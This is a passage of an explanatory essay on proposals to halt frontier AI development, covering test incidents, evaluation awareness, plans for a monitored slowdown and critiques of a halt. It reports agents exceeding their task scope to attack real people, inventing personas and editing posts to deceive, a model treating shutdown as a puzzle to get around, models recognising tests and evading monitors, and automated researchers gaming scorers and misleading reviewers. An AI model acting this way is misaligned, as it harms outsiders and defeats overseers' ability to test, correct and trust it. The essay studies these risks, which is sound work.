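The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident two weeks later. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents practise hacking. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters off. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

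AISI found 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, invented several people, and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

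In AISI's figures, 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and they must have occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. Five other models took no such actions in a total of 44 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the comparison between models is suggestive at best.

The set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its task, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But AISI reports that some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Its analysis has so far produced mixed results on when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and how far they thought the situation was fictional.

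The Hugging Face attack and the British runs both happened during hacking tests with safety filters switched off, and in both some of the tasks were impossible or seemed so. Neither shows how often agents would do such things in ordinary use. But they weaken the objection that only contrived experiments produce alarming behaviour, because in both cases agents went beyond anything the testers had set up and deceived people or attacked systems to finish a task. They also fit the commenter's prediction better than they fit the hope that clearer instructions will be enough. The ExploitGym instructions stated that only the specified weakness counted, and the agents went to great lengths to get round that rule.

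### Tests that models recognise

A test that finds no danger is weak evidence of safety if dangerous models can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often do this. Their benchmark measures how reliably a model can tell records of the evaluations that companies now report from records of ordinary use. To help designers find out which of their tests are recognizable, it also estimates how easily models can spot each one.

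In a related measurement from the shutdown experiments, Google DeepMind had a model read Gemini's written reasoning in the runs where Gemini did not comply at once, and people checked a sample of the verdicts. In 33% of those runs, the reasoning included questions about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% when the prompt had told Gemini in advance to comply, though far fewer runs failed in that case. Awareness of a test went together with worse behaviour here, because Gemini often treated the shutdown as a puzzle to get around. The ExploitGym agents also knew they would be scored, and much of their misconduct was an attempt to fool the scorer. In the invented example above, suppose that such misunderstandings raised false alarms from 2% to 10% of safe models, while the test still caught only 20% of dangerous ones. The chance that a flagged model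 was dangerous would then fall from 53% to 18%.

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, passed a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is a much smaller improvement than the fall from 48% to zero. Astra may behave better in general and better still in situations like the Hugging Face incident, which had just embarrassed OpenAI, or it may have recognised the test.

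Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness. To measure that awareness, OpenAI searches a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and counts the cases where the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This method finds only what the model writes down. The system card reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. A low count of such cases would therefore be weak evidence that Astra believed the test was real work.

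### Whether good news can count

If advocates of a halt cite every alarm and dismiss every clean result, a sceptic can fairly ask what evidence would change their minds. Some of the asymmetry is justified, because one success proves that a model has an ability, while no number of failed attempts proves that it lacks it. But if alarms count as evidence, clean results must too, because a clean result is uninformative only if the test raises an alarm equally often for safe and dangerous models, and an alarm would then be uninformative as well. So anyone who cites Sol's 48% as a sign of danger has to treat Astra's 0% as at least a little reassuring. How reassuring it is depends on what share of dangerous models the test would catch, and nobody knows that share for Astra.

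Repeated testing helps less when the results are not independent. With the weaker test in the example, ten clean results in a row would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.4% if they were independent. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, in which case the tenth clean result adds hardly anything to the first.

The objection does not defeat Barnett and Thiergart's position, which is narrower than the slogan that tests can never show safety. It applies only to the current paradigm, in which researchers infer what a model can do from how it behaves. Other evidence could in principle count in a model's favour, such as a reliable way of reading its aims from its weights, which would not depend on whether the model noticed the test. The draft treaty also names conditions for lifting a halt, and although they are vague, naming them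 leaves the position open to refutation.

### Whether the evidence changed decisions

The July incidents quickly changed how people run tests. AISI is limiting its agents' internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation, paused work that did not meet the new rules, and now requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely. The incidents also had some effect on the wider argument, since Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing the frontier.

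An alarming test result has also kept a model off the market. Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Barnett and Thiergart hoped evaluations could have this kind of effect, although here the company acted on its own tests and could still reverse its decision. The case also shows that a clean result for one model is weak evidence about the next, because GPT-6 Astra had scored 0% on OpenAI's test for the same fault just weeks before.

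Evidence of danger does not always stop a company from releasing a model. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's tests found that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model on 3 September. Advocates of a halt would have wanted the same finding to stop further training. Barnett and Thiergart see such a result as the latest point at which someone must act, and they warn against waiting for one.

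## The case for using a halt to do alignment research

If governments stopped training AI for ten years and then resumed with the same methods, they would face the same danger. Most advocates of a halt therefore want researchers to spend the time on alignment, but they disagree about which research would help and whether it requires stronger AI than exists now. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, want governments to be ready to stop for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Even if alignment is easy, they expect leaders to need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

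### Five ways to use the time

Some researchers want to understand minds in general before anyone builds a stronger one. They ask what makes a system an agent, what it means for an agent to have a goal, and whether the goal survives when the agent learns or rewrites itself. With good answers, engineers could design a system to have a particular goal instead of training it and hoping it acquires that goal. MIRI's old work on idealised reasoners was research of this kind. A commenter replying to the AI Futures Project names MIRI, John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes as people who do this work, and argues that computing power is basically useless for it and will remain so for decades. A halt would therefore hardly slow it. But theorists who cannot test their ideas on real systems may go wrong for years without noticing.

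Other researchers would study the models that already exist. In interpretability research, they try to work out what a model's weights compute. They also run controlled experiments on "model organisms", models that they train to have a flaw such as a hidden aim. Because they know what the flaw is, they can check whether a method detects it and whether further training removes it. They need enough chips to run the models and access to the weights, which the leading companies keep secret. Their main difficulty is that a method that finds a planted flaw in today's models may miss one that arises naturally in a much stronger system.

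Several programmes aim to design AI that is safe by construction. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who won the Turing Award, proposes a system he calls Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. One part would form theories that explain the data it receives, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for science, or to estimate how likely another AI's planned actions are to cause harm and block the risky ones. The British research funder ARIA set up a programme called Safeguarded AI, which is based on mathematical proof. Experts would write a formal model of the place where an AI will work, such as an electricity grid, and specify which outcomes are unacceptable. The AI would then have to prove that its plan avoids those outcomes, and a simpler program would check the proof. The proof is reliable only to the extent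 that the formal model is accurate, and nobody has a formal model of the whole world.

Existing AI systems could also do alignment research during a halt, since most proposals would let people keep running them. Companies already intend to hand much of this research to AI. Using AI this way is the most disputed of the five programmes.

The slowest proposal is to raise human intelligence first. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that smarter humans might solve a problem that today's researchers cannot. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, promotes raising intelligence through reproductive genetics, with parents choosing or editing embryos. The children would need about twenty years to grow up and train as researchers, so this plan makes sense only if the halt lasts decades.

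A second commenter in the discussion with the AI Futures Project called intelligence enhancement the obvious answer to what a long halt is for. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, considered it less important because the enhanced people might race to build superintelligence, and do it faster because they were smarter. The commenter explained that they meant raising the whole population's average IQ by three standard deviations, or 45 points, which Kokotajlo thought almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. A few hundred exceptional alignment researchers might be enough, without any change to the population as a whole. But then only the halt would stop other gifted people from working on superintelligence.

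### Plan A

The main rival to a freeze is a slow climb. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course it calls Plan A and describes it year by year. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, and an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blog of Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, events would run as follows:

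1. The two governments find nearly all the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that both can audit.
2. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models in those data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment and other problems.
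4. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Humans continue to make policy. Work on superintelligence comes after that.

Companies would have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, but conversations with customers would stay private. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the agreement began.

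During the long pause, safety would at first depend on control, meaning precautions that should work even if the AI systems are hostile. Guards would search people entering and leaving the data centres. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Models from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that researchers would then try to make the expert-level systems honest and cooperative. Those systems would help to develop successors whose safety people could understand or even prove. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

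The group prefers this to a freeze mainly because it expects any agreement to fail eventually. Alexander mentions the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A cheating government might also hide about 1.5% of its computing power, and the group calculates that it would then need somewhat more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until small laboratories could train dangerous models, and wars and pandemics would remain possible. The group therefore wants to do as much alignment research as it can in a limited period. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues that the later developers slow down, the more their AI systems speed up safety research, and the stronger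 the systems that researchers can study.

One of the plan's authors estimates a roughly 35% to 40% risk that an agreement would dissolve or lose most of its effect within five years. If that risk stayed constant, an agreement would have about a 40% chance of lasting ten years and a 10% chance of lasting twenty-five. Constant risk is a crude assumption, since habits and institutions might make an older agreement sturdier. But anyone who accepts figures like these has good reason to doubt a plan that needs decades, including one that waits for a new generation of researchers.

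Plan A has serious risks. Kokotajlo gives it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and he would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that computing power and forbidden techniques would accumulate while the plan was under way. A project that broke the rules could apply all the forbidden techniques almost at once and might have superintelligence within a week. Anyone who feared this would be tempted to break the rules first.

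A freeze can create the same problem. A commenter on *AI 2040* pointed out that if factories kept expanding and chips kept improving during a freeze, AI would advance much faster when it ended, perhaps enough to make the freeze a net harm. The commenter suggested reducing the number of chips instead. MIRI's draft treaty partly addresses this problem by banning research on better AI chips and allowing a cap on annual chip production. Plan A can't restrict chips as much because its expert-level systems need a great deal of computing power.

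### Whether anyone can learn to align systems that don't exist

The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether researchers can learn to align stronger systems without building them. Amodei compares studying early models to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology, which suggests that researchers do need to build the stronger systems. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but could plausibly need only a few years with the help of a billion honest human-level AI systems thinking a hundred times faster than people.

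The last few years give this view some support. Researchers could not have studied the coordinated deception by the Hugging Face agents in the models of 2023. But OpenAI discovered it only after the agents had attacked another company, and advocates of a freeze fear learning this way. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They also note that there is no reliable way to predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, so developers who plan to stop just short of the danger may stop too late.

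Kokotajlo accepts part of this argument. He says a capable system might hide its misalignment, so developers can't count on seeing their mistakes. Experiments on expert-level systems would then be much less informative than Plan A requires, for the same reason that clean test results are weak evidence when models recognise tests. Both plans also end with a step from systems people have studied to an unstudied superintelligence. Plan A makes that step shorter, but it requires people to run dangerous systems for years beforehand.

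Researchers would still have useful work to do early in a freeze. They can't yet read a model's aims from its weights, and they can work on that problem with existing models. Governments could therefore freeze AI capabilities first and consider a monitored increase if research on those models stalled. This order seems better if the agreement is likely to last, but worse if it is likely to collapse within a few years, because researchers would have had less help from AI by then. Kokotajlo himself wrote that his group included a shutdown among its scenarios because it is a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

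### Letting AI systems do the research

Plan A and the AI companies both rely on AI systems to do most of the alignment research, which Scher and colleagues consider an irresponsible gamble. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, its team for developing this approach, and Scher and colleagues complain that no company has published a detailed plan. They object that early human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable systems would have a better chance but are also more likely to be dangerous. Developers would also need either aligned systems or a way to get honest work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely and that it would be hard to justify confidence in either.

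Another difficulty arises even if the systems are not plotting anything. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at AISI, consider a chain in which each generation of AI helps to judge whether the next is safe. This requires decisions that people make badly and can't easily check, such as how much an honesty test reveals about a system thought too risky to release, or how much evidence ten studies provide when they share an assumption. The researchers call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

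They expect AI systems to make this worse. Developers train them to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people overlook. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they may make mistakes that no human would make. Later experiments usually expose an error in physics, but an error in alignment may come to light only after someone has released a dangerous system. The risk also builds up with each generation. If each judgement had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous successor, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one over ten generations would be about 40%.

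The best evidence in favour of automation comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The study covered ten known faults, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. The copies could see one another's results and try again for up to 48 hours. The scoring program rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

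The automated researchers reduced all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on an unseen test for each fault, and their best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one, taking 6.4 hours on average. Giving the AI a human idea to start from did not help.

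The comparison is biased towards the AI, because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct contest. They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a high score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts, but they warn that an AI that pursued high scores more strongly might manipulate the tests.

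In a second experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a model about as capable as itself. In roughly 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that raised the unfinished model's score on a simulated audit of the ten faults to 65%. The finished Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This experiment is closer to the step from one model generation to the next than the work on small models is. But Anthropic had already given the unfinished version some alignment training, and the audit measured only those ten faults.

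None of this answers Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues say their own results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. They chose faults that existing tests can measure, so a program could give the AI feedback after every attempt on whether it was improving. No such test exists for a hidden aim in a system clever enough to pass the tests. They also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive training on other tasks, which AI companies normally do. The study does weaken one argument for Plan A by showing that AI systems available in 2026 can already do a useful kind of alignment research. A freeze would leave those systems in place but give up whatever stronger ones could do on the harder problems.

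### What a strict halt would forbid

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Together with the treaty's restrictions on research, these limits would leave most of the programmes above at least partly legal:

| Use of the time | What it needs | Status under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of agency and goals | Researchers and little computing | Legal unless it shows how to build more capable general AI |
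| Interpretability and experiments on existing models | Model weights, chips and small training runs | Mostly legal |
| Designs safe by construction | New methods and eventually large training runs | Legal for narrow uses; banned for a general system at frontier scale |
| Research by existing AI systems | Chips to run them | Legal under monitoring |
| Research by stronger AI systems | New frontier models | Banned |
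| Raising human intelligence | Genetics research and decades | Outside the treaty |

The limits on computing power would hardly affect work like Anthropic's. One of the chips that Chen and colleagues used performs roughly 2 × 10^18 operations in half an hour, so the training for all 1,601 attempts would take fewer than 10^22 operations in total. The rules on research could be a bigger obstacle. Inspectors would check that runs large enough to need approval used only approved methods, and would treat a new method as evidence of forbidden research. Alignment researchers often invent new training methods, and one that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. An office of the treaty's technical body would have to decide whether such work is forbidden.

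Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little, because it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up work on superintelligence. That reasoning looks weaker a year later, because an AI that can search through hundreds of training methods for one that reduces deception could presumably also search for one that increases capability. A halt that began now might therefore require monitoring the AI systems that do its alignment research.

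The treaty could also affect research far from today's AI. Scher and colleagues want members to be able to restrict other routes to general AI, and mention connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion proposed copying wise people's minds into computers instead of building superintelligence from scratch. Copying minds would probably depend on such maps.

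### Publishing research or restricting it

Plan A would make companies publish nearly everything about how they train AI, while the draft treaty would forbid anyone to publish or teach prohibited research. In Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee argues for openness, citing METR's experience preparing a report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI. METR had to justify each question in advance and could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Companies could remove information from the report, and for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss the material. Under full openness, outside scientists could notice dangers they had not known to ask about, and rival companies could spot violations. The employee concedes that this would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China.

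Critics worry more about what others would do with the published methods. A commenter on *AI 2040* warned that people might use them to make models they have already downloaded dangerously capable. Another noted that publication can't be undone, which is a reason for caution when nobody is sure of the right policy. In the discussion with the AI Futures Project, a supporter of much stricter rules argued that most progress in AI has come from researchers freely sharing their ideas, citing Google's paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He wanted only researchers with security clearance to see advanced work, and he wanted the United States and China to keep officials in each other's laboratories at all times.

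Someone then asked what would happen if those researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, and either could use it in secret. The supporter of strict rules agreed that this would be very bad and hoped only for more time. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules if there were political will and a way to limit the harm, but feared that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

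Much of this dispute depends on whether training continues. While companies are building stronger models, outsiders need to know what they are doing, and openness gives them the most information. Once training stops, companies produce fewer new secrets, and the main danger is that someone will publish a cheaper way to build superintelligence. Under a compromise already in the draft treaty, research that is controlled but not banned would go to the technical body for review instead of to the public. Alignment results could still be published unless they also showed how to build more capable systems.

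### When to end a halt

The draft treaty, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI all tie the end of a halt to evidence of safety. The hardest condition to judge is the draft treaty's, that experts should agree alignment methods would work on superintelligence. During a halt, researchers could build a record of success only on weaker systems, and the experts would have to guess whether it carried over to superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers could not safely run the equivalent experiment on a superintelligence.

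Researchers could test their understanding by predicting how a slightly stronger model would behave and then training it. A strict halt forbids this if the model is large enough. However, one of the draft treaty's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions is a single, globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. The freeze, too, would then end in monitored development of stronger AI, but after years of research and with one project instead of several competing companies. Plan A also allows for waiting if necessary. Alexander writes that if the aligned systems in charge after 2040 asked for time until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give it to them.

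Someone would still have to decide that the conditions had been met. Under the draft treaty, that decision would apparently fall to the Executive Council, where the United States and China must agree. Either country could then keep the halt in place against the other's wishes. The country that wanted to resume could only withdraw from the treaty, and it would lose its large chip clusters if it did.

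## The case against putting this work first

This technical work prepares for a halt that may never happen, and it takes money and skilled people away from other uses. Some critics also want a halt but think campaigning would bring it sooner. Others would rather have the engineers work on current models, fear what governments would do with the tools, or see no need for a halt.

### Political will

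A government needs no new technology to close a data centre. Officials can cut the power, inspectors can be stationed in the building, and satellites can detect whether it still gives off heat. People who think political will is what's missing conclude that a halt could begin this way as soon as leaders wanted one, so the effort should go into persuading them. Recent events support this view. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Better monitoring hardware would probably not have changed Trump's or Huang's mind.

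Scher and colleagues agree that political will is lacking, and their treaty also starts with inspectors. Monitoring devices on the chips would come later and would reduce the economic loss from a halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country uses 60% of its AI chips to answer customers' questions and 40% to train new models. A government that can't tell the two uses apart has to close every data centre, while one that can gives up only 40% of its chips. Leaders need less conviction to accept the smaller loss, which matters if the halt lasts for decades, because they would have to accept the loss again every year.

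Leaders who see no danger won't agree to a halt even if it becomes less expensive. Verification research helps most once leaders are worried and hesitate only because of the expense or because rivals might cheat. Harack and colleagues argue that investment now can shape what is politically possible later, but nobody has yet negotiated a halt, so there is no direct evidence that better tools would lead to one.

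Technical work and campaigning also compete less than the objection suggests. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, initiated what Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. About 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits spent several days there planning what to build. If barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, turning all of them into campaigners would add little to a movement that has already gathered 50,000 signatures.

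### Alignment work on current models

If Amodei is right about how much another year or two of alignment research could achieve, engineers who build verification devices might do more good by working on alignment instead. Alignment research would be useful whether or not governments ever agree to a halt, while much of the verification work would be wasted if they don't.

Verification should come before alignment only if the chance that governments ever use the verification tools, multiplied by the amount the tools would then reduce the risk of catastrophe, is greater than the reduction from spending the same effort on alignment. Kokotajlo's estimate of 5% to 20% for something like Plan A is a rough guide to that chance. At 10%, the tools, when used, would have to reduce the risk by more than ten times as much as the alignment work would.

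An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, adds that safety work needs better AI. Every leading company plans to use increasingly capable AI to monitor other AI agents for misbehaviour, improve its cybersecurity and do alignment research. Without these systems, the employee writes, safe AI would be far harder to reach, and perhaps impossible. Anthropic's experiment on ten known faults supports this only in part, because researchers would still have the model that did the work after a halt.

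Scher and colleagues think *a* is small because developers have not solved much easier problems. Cleverly worded requests can still get leading models to break their rules, and some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to stop them. These failures have become rarer in some tests, as GPT-6 Astra's results show, but such tests may miss a system that hides its aims.

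Companies also have commercial reasons to fund alignment research. A model that does what customers ask is easier to sell, and the OpenAI employee notes that alignment research can improve capabilities as well as safety. A donor who funds another alignment researcher may therefore be adding to work that would go ahead anyway. One who funds a verification engineer probably isn't, because no company earns money by proving that it has stopped training. The value of *p* is also higher if governments could use verification tools to enforce the speed limits that Amodei himself wants. These points make a reasonable case for funding some verification work, but they would not persuade someone who thinks alignment research is about to succeed.

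### Surveillance and concentrated power

To stop secret training, governments would have to know who owns the chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, they would also have to know what researchers are working on. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research the treaty would ban, and propose checking on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They admit that governments could abuse these powers.

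Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, expect such powers to grow. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium that is hard to make. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck because the main techniques are widely known and other states can match the leading models within months. A government determined to stop dangerous models from spreading might therefore go further and license each new model, ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and restrict researchers' travel. Narayanan and Kapoor want advocates of such controls to say where they would stop. They also note that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened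 a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

Some readers of Astral Codex Ten worried about the officials who would enforce a limit on AI. One asked what would prevent whoever set the limit from creating an artificial shortage for profit, and how many innocent people would suffer if the government sent immigration officers to hunt for illegal data centres. Another replied that officers could shut down a data centre and send its staff home, but can't enforce immigration law without detaining people.

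Scott Alexander defends Plan A's chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares them with American rules on potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies must register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would also have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Alexander says the medicine rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but have not produced a surveillance state. He estimates that Plan A would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about average for an American industry to about the 95th percentile.

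Ordinary computers would mostly be exempt. An H100 costs about $40,000, and Plan A estimates that someone would need to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. If production of consumer devices approached twice its present level, governments might tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they couldn't train AI. Alexander accepts one real loss of freedom, a ban on training new open-weight models. The plan would make companies publish their methods instead, so that many companies in several countries could build comparable systems. He concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban and drop the publication rule, which would leave power more concentrated than before.

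The comparison with medicines works for chips but not for MIRI's restrictions on research. Drug inspectors count pills and don't investigate which ideas chemists are working on. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is necessary here because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model requires. They warn that ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to produce one, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable. They therefore propose a treaty to monitor a few tens of thousands of specialists, so that it isn't necessary to monitor everyone later.

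Advocates of a halt answer the wider fear of government abuse by pointing out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, making their use transparent and placing them under the control of several countries. Shared control would be a weak safeguard at first, since the treaty's council would begin with only the United States and China. The advocates' main argument is still that superintelligence would give far greater power to whoever controlled it.

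### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there will be any such sudden leap in power. They think AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but gradually, as earlier technologies did, which is what they mean by "normal". According to Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter, researchers improve the models, companies build products with them, early users experiment, and organisations change how they work over decades. When factory owners first got electricity, they replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took about 40 years to learn to rearrange factories around the assembly line.

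Slow adoption would also give people time to catch dangerous faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control over something important. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect lies. But slow adoption is a weaker safeguard against systems that behave well until they have enough power to stop pretending.

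Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements showed that it would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund similar research on AI and to invest in resilience, society's ability to limit and recover from harm. Paying people to find software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA and strengthening the security of hospitals and power grids would all help, whether or not an attacker uses AI. Restricting AI to a few companies could make matters worse, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it, and only those companies' staff would have enough access to do serious safety research.

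Scher and colleagues don't think resilience is enough. Attackers may have an advantage over defenders in some fields, such as biological weapons. Even where defenders can eventually win, AI may be able to attack computer systems before anyone has finished securing them. Scher and colleagues also expect superintelligence to invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. On the nearer threats, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a biological weapon, and that governments can restrict these directly. They have no comparable reply on superintelligence because they don't expect anything like it to arrive suddenly.

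### The self-improvement debate

Narayanan accepted in his 2026 lecture that the theory would stop applying if something such as recursive self-improvement broke the usual pattern. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identifies this as the main disagreement between the two groups. The project expects AI systems to begin a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and then advance far beyond what Narayanan and Kapoor consider possible.

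The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal research for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. People still control the research, but METR saw signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more.

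Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its own safety policy for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Progress at a constant twice the old rate would bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace over the next three years, compared with 28 years' worth if the rate doubled again each year.

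Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, and that this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the details would help other companies speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own index of test scores and covers one company. The OpenAI employee also notes that companies have greatly increased the computation they use to run AI systems that write code and design experiments. That increase may explain some of the gain that METR attributes to AI.

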